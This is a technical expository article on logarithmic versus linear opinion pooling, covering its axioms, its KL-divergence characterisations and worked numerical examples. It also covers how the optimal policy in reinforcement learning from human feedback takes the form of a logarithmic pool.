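# Logarithmic opinion pooling and its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback

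## The problem of combining several distributions into one

Opinion pooling is the combination of several probability distributions over the same outcomes into a single distribution. A group needs it when its members hold different probabilities but have to act on one set. One method, logarithmic opinion pooling, multiplies the distributions together, each raised to a power that reflects how much it should count, then rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians worked out much of the theory between the 1960s and the 1980s, mostly with panels of experts in mind. The same kind of product has since appeared in machine learning, as the optimal solution to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models on human judgements.

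The problem of combining several opinions into one predates reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) gives several examples: a panel of climate experts that must give a government one report, a jury that must reach a verdict although its members disagree, a statistician who wants to combine several colleagues' priors into one, and a person torn between a cautious and a bold view of a mountain hike. Robert Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) considers a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and needs a single distribution for the analysis. If the experts all agree, the obvious choice is to adopt their shared opinion, but there is no obvious choice once they disagree even mildly. Suppose three climate experts put the probability of a given rise in temperature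 at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The plain average is 0.5, but a group that trusts the first expert most could reasonably want a lower figure, and averaging is only one of many ways to combine the numbers.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

A *source* is anything that supplies one of the distributions, such as an expert, an annotator who compares answers, a reward model, or a language model. A *pooling rule* is a function that takes the sources' distributions over a common set of outcomes and returns one distribution over that set. Most rules also need a *weight* for each source, a non-negative number w that sets how much influence the source has. In the two main rules, the weights sum to one.

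The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average. With n sources and distributions p₁ to pₙ, the pooled probability of an outcome x is

$$P_{\text{lin}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i(x)$$

The *logarithmic pool* replaces the sum with a product and the multiplication by weights with powers:

$$P_{\text{log}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)^{w_i}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

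The constant Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Before that rescaling, the logarithm of the pooled probability is the weighted average of the sources' log probabilities, which gives the method its name. Many authors call it a "geometric pool" because the product is a weighted geometric mean. If the weights do not sum to one, the formula still yields a distribution, but the result is no longer an average, and *multiplicative combination* is a better name.

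The two rules can give very different results, for example when two sources assign probabilities to three possible replies to a question, A, B and C. Source 1 gives A a high probability and C almost none, source 2 does the reverse, and both give B a moderate probability.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Source 2 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
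| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Linear pool, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The linear figures are simple averages. The logarithmic pool with equal weights uses the square root of the product of the two probabilities. This is √(0.60 × 0.02) ≈ 0.110 for A, the same for C, and 0.38 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.599, gives roughly 0.18 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.18 for C.

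With equal weights, the linear pool is equivalent to picking one of the two sources at random and sampling a reply from it. It returns A or C 62% of the time, even though one of the sources gives each of these replies only a 2% chance. The logarithmic pool gives B most of the probability, well above the 38% that both sources gave it. Shifting weight towards source 1 makes A the most probable reply under the linear pool, while B still leads under the logarithmic pool. Giving one source a weight of one and the rest zero turns either rule into what Dietrich and List call an "expert rule" or dictatorship, in which the pool copies that source's distribution.

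The logarithmic pool also needs a restriction that the linear pool does not. If source 1 gave C zero probability and source 2 gave A and B zero probability, every product would be zero, and the products could not be rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich and List therefore define the rule only for sources that give every outcome a positive probability.

### Early history

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits the logarithmic pool to Peter Hammond, citing Genest and Zidek's 1986 survey of the field, *Combining Probability Distributions*. The logarithmic pool later became prominent because of an idea from Albert Madansky. In RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964), he proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities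 by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Michael Bacharach worked on the problem through the 1970s, and his axioms for group choice led him to the linear pool. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool meets Madansky's requirement. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) then described every rule that meets it in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

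### Beliefs and preferences

Whether B's rise to 0.63 is good or bad depends on which of two things the numbers represent.

On the first reading, a distribution is a *belief about what is true*. Facts about the world make one reply to the question correct, and source 1 gives a 60% probability that it is A. New evidence can help identify the correct reply, and once it is known, we can score the sources and the pool by how much probability they gave it.

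On the second reading, a distribution is a *preference expressed as choice probabilities*. Suppose the three replies are drafts of a condolence letter. If source 1 were repeatedly asked to pick one, it would pick A about 60% of the time. An observer could check whether 0.60 describes those choices accurately, but no later event will show that source 1 was wrong to prefer A. It is also less clear what would count as evidence about the letter, or why two people with different tastes should revise their choices in the same direction when they learn something.

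Bacharach made a similar distinction in *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion* (1975). People may rank a set of actions differently because they have different objectives, or solely because they disagree about the probable outcomes. Disinterested consultants differ only in the second way, so the task is to reconcile their opinions about facts. Bacharach set up a framework in which people could differ in both ways. Two sets of axioms led to a linear pool of the probabilities. Under another set, no procedure that combines the probabilities in one step and the objectives in another can produce the group's ranking. He noted that this negative result depends on requiring the procedure to handle extreme differences over the ranking of actions.

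Dietrich and List similarly distinguish between *epistemic* and *procedural* grounds for a pooling rule. On epistemic grounds, the pooled opinion should reflect the evidence or track the truth, which is a reason to give more competent people more weight. On procedural grounds, it should represent the members fairly, which may be a reason to weight them equally. The belief reading fits the first aim better and the preference reading the second, though only loosely, since a committee of forecasters might also insist on an equal say for each member. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one, and that epistemic grounds favour rules that multiply the members' probabilities. This makes the logarithmic pool harder to justify for human preferences, because the best-known argument for it concerns how a group should handle shared evidence.

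### From rewards to probabilities

Preferences often arrive as scores or as comparisons, and a pooling rule needs probabilities. The usual bridge is the *Luce distribution*, after R. Duncan Luce's work on choice in 1959. Give each reply x a number r(x), its *reward*, with higher numbers for better replies. The Luce distribution then gives each reply a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

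$$P(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{r(y)}}$$

When there are only two replies to choose from, the formula reduces to the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring x to y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches one as x's reward increasingly exceeds the other.

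Source 1 in the example fits this description exactly. If C has a reward of zero, A must have a reward of about 3.40 and B about 2.94 to give the probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. In comparisons between two options, source 1 would pick A over B about 61% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. The model is useful because one can also work out the rewards from enough recorded comparisons.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between rewards matter. Multiplying every reward by a constant does change the probabilities. Doubling source 1's rewards, for example, sharpens its distribution to about 0.71, 0.29 and less than 0.01, although the ranking stays the same. The scale of the rewards therefore reflects how consistently a source chooses, which is separate from what it likes best. The model also assumes that the odds between A and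 B stay the same whether or not C is on offer. Real choosers can violate this assumption, for instance when two replies are near copies of each other and split the votes of those who like them.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF turns human judgements into a signal for training a *policy*, which is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from an existing model, the *reference policy*, which has usually already learned to produce fluent and relevant text. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gives a compact account of the standard procedure, which has three steps.

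1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which one they prefer.
2. Developers train a *reward model* on these comparisons. It assigns a number to any response, and under the Bradley-Terry model training looks for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.
3. An optimisation algorithm, often one called Proximal Policy Optimisation, adjusts the policy so that its responses earn high rewards, less a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

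For a single prompt, the objective in the third step is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the penalty, weighted by a coefficient β (beta). The smaller beta is, the more influence the reward has. Without the penalty, it would be optimal to give the highest-scoring response every time, however improbable it was under the reference policy.

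The objective has the elements of a pooling problem, although it does not look like one. The reference policy is a distribution over responses, the rewards define another through the Luce distribution, and training must produce a single policy that takes account of both. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the policy which maximises the objective has the form of a logarithmic pool of the two. Only the Luce distribution is a preference in the ordinary sense. The reference policy reflects the text and the earlier training that produced it, so Vojnovic and Yun are making an interpretation when they describe it as a preference.

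The penalty is a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

KL(p‖q) takes the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under p to its probability under q, then averages the result using the probabilities in p. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Suppose the reference policy is source 1 and the new policy is the equal-weight linear pool, (0.31, 0.38, 0.31). Then KL(policy‖reference) is about 0.64, while KL(reference‖policy) is about 0.34. The first is larger because it averages over the policy's responses, and the policy produces C 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the reference. If the policy gives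 any probability to a response that the reference rules out, KL(policy‖reference) is infinite.

The objective above uses KL(policy‖reference), the *standard KL penalty*. Exchanging the arguments gives KL(reference‖policy), the *swapped KL penalty*. The more common labels are confusing because Vojnovic and Yun call the first "direct" and the second "reverse", while many machine-learning papers use "reverse" for the first. Vojnovic and Yun analyse GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model. In their analysis, GRPO's penalty behaves essentially like the swapped version, which they give as one of the reasons why the policy GRPO converges to is not a logarithmic pool.

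## How the multiplicative rule behaves

The logarithmic pool is easiest to follow on a log scale. For each outcome, we average the logarithms of the sources' probabilities using the weights, then exponentiate the average. We then divide each exponentiated value by the sum of these values. The table shows these steps for the two sources in the earlier example, with weights of 0.7 on source 1 and 0.3 on source 2. All logarithms are natural.

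| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability, source 1 | −0.51 | −0.97 | −3.91 |
| Log probability, source 2 | −3.91 | −0.97 | −0.51 |
| Weighted average | −1.53 | −0.97 | −2.89 |
| Exponential of the average | 0.216 | 0.380 | 0.055 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.652 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

On a natural log scale, the gap between 0.02 and 0.38 is 2.94, while the gap between 0.38 and 0.60 is only 0.46. The rule is much more sensitive to differences among small probabilities than among large ones, which is why A finishes behind B even though the more heavily weighted source prefers A.

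The normalising constant Z cancels when we compare two outcomes:

$$\frac{P_{\text{log}}(x)}{P_{\text{log}}(y)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(y)}\right)^{w_i}$$

The pooled odds of A against B depend only on each source's odds of A against B, not on C. For sources that are Luce distributions, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) show in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that averaging the sources' utilities (called rewards here) and converting the average into probabilities gives exactly the logarithmic pool.

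### Two outcomes: averaging log-odds

With two outcomes, a single probability p describes each distribution, and the ratio formula turns into an average of log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives the example of pooling (0.001, 0.999) with (0.5, 0.5) at equal weights. The first source's log-odds for the first outcome are about −6.91 and the second source's are zero. Their average, −3.45, corresponds to a probability of about 0.03, so the logarithmic pool is roughly (0.03, 0.97), while the linear pool would be roughly (0.25, 0.75).

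They argue that the logarithmic answer is more sensible if the sources are *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes a source gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. A calibrated source needs strong evidence to go as low as 0.1%, whereas a forecast of 50% reflects no evidence either way. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, apply the same reasoning to two weather models, one giving a 0.1% chance of a major hurricane and the other 20%. The linear pool gives about 10%, which in their example could lead to a mandatory evacuation, while the logarithmic pool gives about 1.6%.

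This is a good reason to go below the linear average, but it does not show that 3% is the right forecast in the first example. If the second source knows nothing, the best forecast is the first source's 0.1%, and averaging the first source's log-odds with the second's zero discards half the evidence. Giving the uninformed source a smaller weight would discard less of it, provided the group knew which source that was.

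### Two divergences and two pools

Both pools are also solutions to an optimisation problem. Suppose we want the distribution p with the smallest weighted average KL divergence from the sources. Because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, there are two versions of this problem:

$$J_1(p) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_i), \qquad J_2(p) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p)$$

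*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* (Abbas, 2009) showed that, because of this asymmetry, the logarithmic pool minimises J₁ and the linear pool minimises J₂.

The proof that Lee and colleagues give for J₁ takes only a few steps. Expanding the definition of KL divergence gives

$$J_1(p) = \sum_x p(x)\log p(x) \;-\; \sum_x p(x)\log\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

The first term has a coefficient of one because the weights sum to one. The product in the second term equals Z times the pooled probability of x, by the definition of the pool. Substituting this in gives

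$$J_1(p) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_{\text{log}}) - \log Z$$

Only the first term depends on p, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when p = P_log. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) derives the same result by setting the derivative to zero, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one.

For J₂, p enters only through the average of −log p(x) under the linear pool. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, a survey of pooling for continuous quantities, explain that this average is smallest when p is the linear pool itself. The corresponding identity is

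$$J_2(p) = \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{lin}}\,\|\,p) + \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,P_{\text{lin}})$$

In the running example with equal weights, each pool does better on its own criterion:

| | J₁: average KL(p‖source) | J₂: average KL(source‖p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0.645 | 0.341 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.512 | 0.474 |

J₁ averages under p, so it penalizes p for putting probability on an outcome to which any source assigns very little. J₂ averages under the sources, so it penalizes p for giving little probability to an outcome to which any source assigns a lot. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* calls J₁ "zero-forcing" and J₂ "zero-avoiding".

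This result supports the logarithmic pool only to the extent that there is a reason to prefer J₁. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) stresses that the result depends on the order of the arguments. Other measures of distance give other pools, and squared Euclidean distance, for instance, gives the linear pool. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) suggests that philosophers could use a reason to favour a divergence as support for the matching pool, or the reverse. Without an independent reason for one or the other, the argument is circular. In RLHF, the choice of penalty fixes the order of the arguments, since J₁ is a weighted sum of standard KL penalties, one for each of several reference models.

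### The normalising constant as a measure of disagreement

The identity for J₁ also gives Z an interpretation. The KL term is zero at the minimum, so −log Z is the smallest average divergence that any choice of p can achieve.

It is never negative, because a weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights:

$$Z = \sum_x \prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i} \;\le\; \sum_x \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x) = 1$$

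The two sides are equal only if all the sources with positive weight have the same distribution. So −log Z is zero when they agree fully, rises as their distributions overlap less, and becomes infinite if no outcome has positive probability under all of them. In the running example it is 0.51 with equal weights and 0.43 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It measures disagreement among the sources as weighted, so it would be zero if one source had all the weight.

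The same quantity appears when we score forecasts. The *logarithmic score* of a forecast is the log of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Taking logs of the pooling formula gives

$$\log P_{\text{log}}(x) = \sum_i w_i \log p_i(x) - \log Z$$

The pool therefore beats the sources' average score by exactly −log Z, whichever outcome occurs. In the equal-weight example, this gain is 0.51. The linear pool gains 1.04 if the outcome is A or C, and nothing if it is B. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, under the logarithmic score, no forecast has a larger guaranteed gain than the logarithmic pool. Under the quadratic score, which penalises squared errors in the probabilities, no forecast has a larger guaranteed gain than the linear pool.

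In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) place both pools in a larger family of averages indexed by a number r. The linear pool has r = 1, the logarithmic pool has r = 0, and negative values move the result towards the smallest probability that any source gave. They prove that every rule with r between 0 and 1 scores at least as well as the average source on every outcome, and they construct cases in which rules outside that range do worse. Disagreement among the sources thus makes the pool better than a source picked at random, but it does not make the pool better than the best source. For example, if A is the correct reply, source 1 does better than the equal-weight logarithmic pool, because source 1 gave A 60% and the pool gave it only 18%.

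### Vetoes and compromises

If a source with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the outcome's pooled probability is also zero. Lee and colleagues call this a veto. It happens however small the weight is, because zero raised to any positive power is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

A low weight reduces the effect of a small probability, but not of a zero. Suppose one source gives an event a 50% chance with a weight of 0.9, and another gives it one in a million with a weight of 0.1. The pooled probability is about 20%. If the second source gives one in a trillion instead, the pooled probability falls to about 6%, and if it gives zero, the pooled probability is zero. The linear pool would stay at about 45% in all three cases. The logarithmic pool thus requires sources to distinguish between tiny probabilities, which may be difficult for people and for models trained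 on limited data.

Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the linear pool to a logical "OR", which keeps whatever any source supports, and the product to an "AND", which favours regions where the sources overlap. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example where the "AND" behaviour is clearly attractive. One source gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. A natural interpretation is that each source has strong evidence against the outcome it rates at 0.04%. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6%. The linear pool gives it about 50% and gives 25% to each of the outcomes that one source had nearly ruled out.

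The same behaviour causes errors in other applications, such as tracking objects with several sensors. Koliander and colleagues report that when the number of objects is unknown, the logarithmic pool is more sensitive to missed detections, because one sensor that fails to register an object can suppress it in the combined result. The linear pool is more sensitive to clutter, which means false alarms from a single sensor. The logarithmic pool is therefore safer when a low probability usually reflects knowledge rather than a failure to notice something.

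A pool can lower a source's expected utility even when it favours an outcome that every source tolerates. Lee and colleagues treat a source's log probabilities as its utilities and compare its expected utility under the pool with that under its own distribution. In the running example, source 1's expected utility falls from −0.75 to −1.42 because the pool gives C 18%. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool cannot make one source better off without making another worse off. The same is true of a logarithmic pool of two sources when there are only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every source. If one source gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01%, 60% and 39.99%, and another reverses the figures for A and C, the pool puts 98% on B and expected utility rises from −0.67 to −0.60 for both. In this example, both sources already gave B the highest probability.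 For some other groups of sources, no choice of positive weights benefits them all.

### Pooling Gaussian distributions

Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions show the contrast for continuous quantities, where sums become integrals. Let source i have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The reciprocal of the variance is its *precision*, which is high when the curve is narrow. The log of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function, and a weighted average of quadratics is another quadratic, so the logarithmic pool is a single Gaussian. Koliander and colleagues give its parameters, which for one dimension are

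$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The pooled precision is the weighted average of the sources' precisions, and sources with higher precision have more influence on the pooled mean. With equal weights, a source with mean 0 and variance 1 and another with mean 10 and variance 4 pool to a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.6.

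If both variances are 1, the logarithmic pool has mean 5 and variance 1. The linear pool keeps two peaks, near 0 and 10, and has variance 26. More generally, Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021) prove in *Combining Probability Distributions: Extending the Logarithmic Pooling Approach* that the logarithmic pool preserves log-concavity, a property of the Gaussian and many other densities that ensures a single peak.

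The pool has a single peak at 5, where each source's density is less than four millionths of its own maximum, yet the pool is no more spread out than either source. This peak marks the point of least severe disagreement, not the agreement implied by calling the product an "AND". If one source is right and the other is faulty, the true value is probably near 0 or near 10, and the pool makes both very improbable. The disagreement measure, −log Z, would reveal the problem because it is 12.5 here, compared with 0.51 for the three replies. The pooled distribution alone would not, because normalising removes Z.

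### Weights that do not sum to one

Everything so far assumes weights that sum to one. Now let them sum to some other positive number W. Dividing each weight by W gives an ordinary logarithmic pool, and the multiplicative combination is that pool raised to the power W and rescaled:

$$q(x) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i} \;=\; \left(\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i/W}\right)^{W}$$

The relative weights determine the compromise between the sources, and the sum of the weights, W, determines how concentrated the combined distribution is. A W above one sharpens the distribution, and a W below one flattens it. When W is not one, combining identical distributions gives a different distribution unless they are uniform over the outcomes they allow. External Bayesianity also fails, because evidence that every source has already taken into account counts W times.

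The argument from KL divergence also changes. Repeating the derivation of the J₁ identity shows that q minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_i) + (W-1)\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

H(p) is the *entropy* of p, which is larger when p is more spread out. When W is above one, the objective penalises spread in addition to divergence from the sources. Without the entropy term, only the divergence is minimised, and the solution is the ordinary logarithmic pool with weights wᵢ/W.

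For continuous quantities, the combined distribution may not exist. Carvalho and colleagues prove that the product always has a finite total when the weights are positive and sum to one. If the weights sum to less than one, the total can be infinite. For example, the square root of a Cauchy density, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has infinite area and cannot be rescaled into a distribution.

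The best-known case with W above one is the *product of experts*, which Razafindralambo and colleagues trace to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 2002. It multiplies the distributions without reweighting them, so every weight is one and W equals the number of sources. Razafindralambo and colleagues also use the name for the equal-weight geometric mean, whose weights sum to one.

The distinction matters most when sources repeat each other. The next table multiplies together several identical copies of source 1.

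| Copies of source 1, each with weight one | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | < 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | < 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | < 0.01 |

Multiplying ten copies of a source turns a mild preference for A over B into near certainty, although the copies contain no more information than one. A logarithmic pool of the copies gives the first row however many there are. Lee and colleagues note that in a group with other sources, the pool avoids this overcounting only if the copies share the original source's weight. Adding a copy of source 1 to the running example and weighting all three entries equally raises source 1's total weight from a half to two thirds and A's pooled probability from 0.18 to 0.30.

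Sharpening is correct, however, when the sources have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors both start from a 10% chance that a patient has a disease. Each then sees the result of a different test, and the results are independent given the patient's true condition. Both doctors arrive at 30%. The logarithmic pool is also 30%, which ignores the fact that two tests point the same way. The plain product gives about 16%, because it counts the low starting probability twice. Koliander and colleagues show that the correct rule for n sources in this situation divides out the extra copies of the shared starting distribution p₀:

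$$P(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)^{1-n}\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)$$

This gives about 62%. A more general version allows arbitrary weights and gives p₀ the exponent 1 − W. When W is one, p₀ drops out and the rule becomes the ordinary logarithmic pool. The general version is correct for certain Gaussian models in which the sources' observations may be correlated. The reported probabilities alone are not enough to choose the weights. Two doctors who both read the same test result would also report 30% each, but the right answer would then be 30%.

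## The axioms that single out the logarithmic pool, and those it breaks

Two doctors who read the same test result can each update their own probability and then pool, or they can pool first and update the pooled probability once. Madansky's requirement, called *external Bayesianity*, is that both orders always give the same answer.

Dietrich and List state it using a *likelihood function* L. This gives each outcome x a positive number L(x), the probability of seeing the evidence if x is true. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. Updating a distribution p means multiplying it by L and rescaling:

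$$p^L(x) = \frac{p(x)\,L(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,L(y)}$$

A pooling rule F is externally Bayesian if, for every group of sources and every L,

$$F(p_1^L,\dots,p_n^L) = F(p_1,\dots,p_n)^L$$

The logarithmic pool passes this test because exponents add. If we ignore constants, which the final rescaling removes, pooling the updated distributions gives

$$\prod_i \big(p_i(x)\,L(x)\big)^{w_i} = L(x)^{\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

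When the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is L times the original product, which is also what the group gets by pooling first and then updating. When they sum to some other number W, updating first raises the likelihood to the power W. The two orders then agree only if L is the same for every outcome, meaning the evidence is uninformative.

Suppose the two sources in the running example see evidence that is four times as probable if A is correct as if B or C is. The two pools below weight the sources equally, and the plain product gives each source a weight of one.

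| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic pool, update first | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic pool, pool first | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Linear pool, update first | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Linear pool, pool first | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Plain product, update first | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Plain product, pool first | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

The plain product fails because updating the sources before pooling them counts the evidence twice, as if it favoured A by sixteen to one. The linear pool fails because updating it changes the weights. Source 1 already favoured A, so it gave this evidence a higher probability than source 2 did. The updated pool is therefore a linear pool of the updated distributions with weights of 0.73 for source 1 and 0.27 for source 2, instead of a half each.

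*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that multiplicative combinations commute with evidence that only rules outcomes out, whatever their weights sum to. Learning that C is wrong corresponds to a likelihood of one for A and B and zero for C, and raising these numbers to any positive power leaves them unchanged. The sum of the weights matters only for evidence that changes the odds between the remaining outcomes.

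*Jeffrey conditioning* is the standard way to update on evidence that changes people's probabilities without making any statement certain, such as a glimpse of a colour in poor light. In *Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, Wagner (2009) proves that a pooling rule for discrete distributions is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning, provided that we describe the evidence by how much it changes the odds. For example, suppose two sources assign probabilities to three outcomes, A, B and C. If both multiply their odds on A by four, pooling before or after the update gives the same result. If both instead set A to 70% and keep their own odds between B and C, the equal-weight logarithmic pool can give A 75%, whereas pooling first and then setting A to 70% leaves it at 70%.

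There are practical reasons to want the order not to matter. Dietrich and List warn that someone could otherwise influence the result by choosing when to disclose information. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) recounts examples Howard Raiffa gave in 1968, in which members of a group might try to gain influence by insisting on pooling opinions before anyone knows the outcome of an experiment. The paper also mentions Genest's point that the members of an externally Bayesian group need not meet again after the data arrive.

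### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Proving that no other rule commutes with updating is harder and requires further assumptions. The most important is *locality*, which requires that the pooled probability of x, before rescaling, not depend on the probabilities the sources gave to other outcomes. Faria and Smith call this a likelihood principle and consider it "strong and rather arbitrary", particularly for distributions over several variables.

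In Faria and Smith's account, Genest's 1984 uniqueness theorem, which leaves only non-negative weights, covers continuous quantities and requires the rule to treat every outcome by the same formula. Genest and colleagues dropped that last requirement in 1986. The most general local rule is then

$$P(x) \;\propto\; g(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here g is any fixed, positive, bounded function of the outcome, and some weights may be negative. The theorem also assumes that we can divide the outcomes into at least four parts of non-zero size, so it does not apply to a set of only three replies. Kevin McConway had already shown in 1978 that the same formula gives the only local rules when the set of outcomes is countable.

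The factor g is compatible with external Bayesianity because it does not depend on the sources' opinions, so multiplying by g or by L first gives the same result. But g acts as a fixed bias. Suppose both sources hold source 1's distribution, and g is 10 for C and 1 for A and B. The group then gives C a probability of 17%, although both sources give it 2%. *Unanimity preservation* rules this out by requiring the group to adopt any distribution that all the sources share. The group can do this for every distribution only if g is constant.

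A logarithmic pool can have negative weights and still preserve unanimity. With weights of 1.5 on source 1 and −0.5 on source 2, the exponents still sum to one, so the rule commutes with updating and preserves any shared distribution. In the running example it gives A about 90%, more than either source does, because it moves away from source 2's opinion as well as towards source 1's. Koliander and colleagues note that negative weights can arise when the outcomes are discrete. But with infinitely many outcomes, a negative exponent can make the products sum to infinity, for instance if source 2's probabilities shrink much faster than source 1's. A rule that must work for every group of sources therefore cannot have negative weights when there are infinitely many outcomes.

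Without locality, even more rules qualify. Dietrich and List note that the weights may depend on the sources' opinions, as long as a shared update never changes the weights. A shared update multiplies every source's probability for x by the same L(x), so it leaves the ratio of one source's probabilities to another's unchanged up to a constant factor. A group could weight two sources equally when this ratio varies little across outcomes, switch to 0.7 and 0.3 when it varies a lot, and still satisfy both external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List call the extra axioms that exclude such rules technical and "arguably not independently compelling", and conclude that the logarithmic pool still lacks a fully convincing axiomatic characterisation. External Bayesianity is therefore a good reason to use some logarithmic pool, but a much weaker reason to keep its weights fixed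 across all possible opinions.

### Merging outcomes

The logarithmic pool's result depends on how finely the group divides the outcomes. Suppose the group only needs to know whether C is the correct reply. It could merge A and B into one outcome, "not C", before pooling, or it could pool over all three replies and then add the pooled probabilities of A and B. Source 1 gives A and B a combined probability of 0.98, and source 2 gives them 0.40.

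| Pooled probability of "A or B", equal weights | Merge, then pool | Pool, then merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.85 | 0.82 |

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines the *marginalisation property* for an arbitrary event. A pooling rule has this property if we always get the same probability for the event whether we pool the full distributions and then compute it, or compute each source's probability for the event and pool only those.

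The logarithmic pool fails because a geometric mean of sums is usually larger than the corresponding sum of geometric means. Merging first gives √(0.98 × 0.40) ≈ 0.63 before rescaling, while the separate geometric means for A and B add up to only 0.11 + 0.38 = 0.49. The two are equal only if the sources divide the merged event between A and B in the same proportions. Otherwise, merging first raises the merged event's pooled probability.

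The difference can be much bigger than three percentage points. Suppose two detectives both give a 50% chance that a stranger committed a crime and 50% that one of two servants did. The first puts 49% on the butler and 1% on the cook, and the second reverses these figures. Pooling over the three suspects with equal weights gives the stranger 78% and the two servants together 22%. The logarithmic pool is guaranteed to preserve agreement only when it covers the whole distribution.

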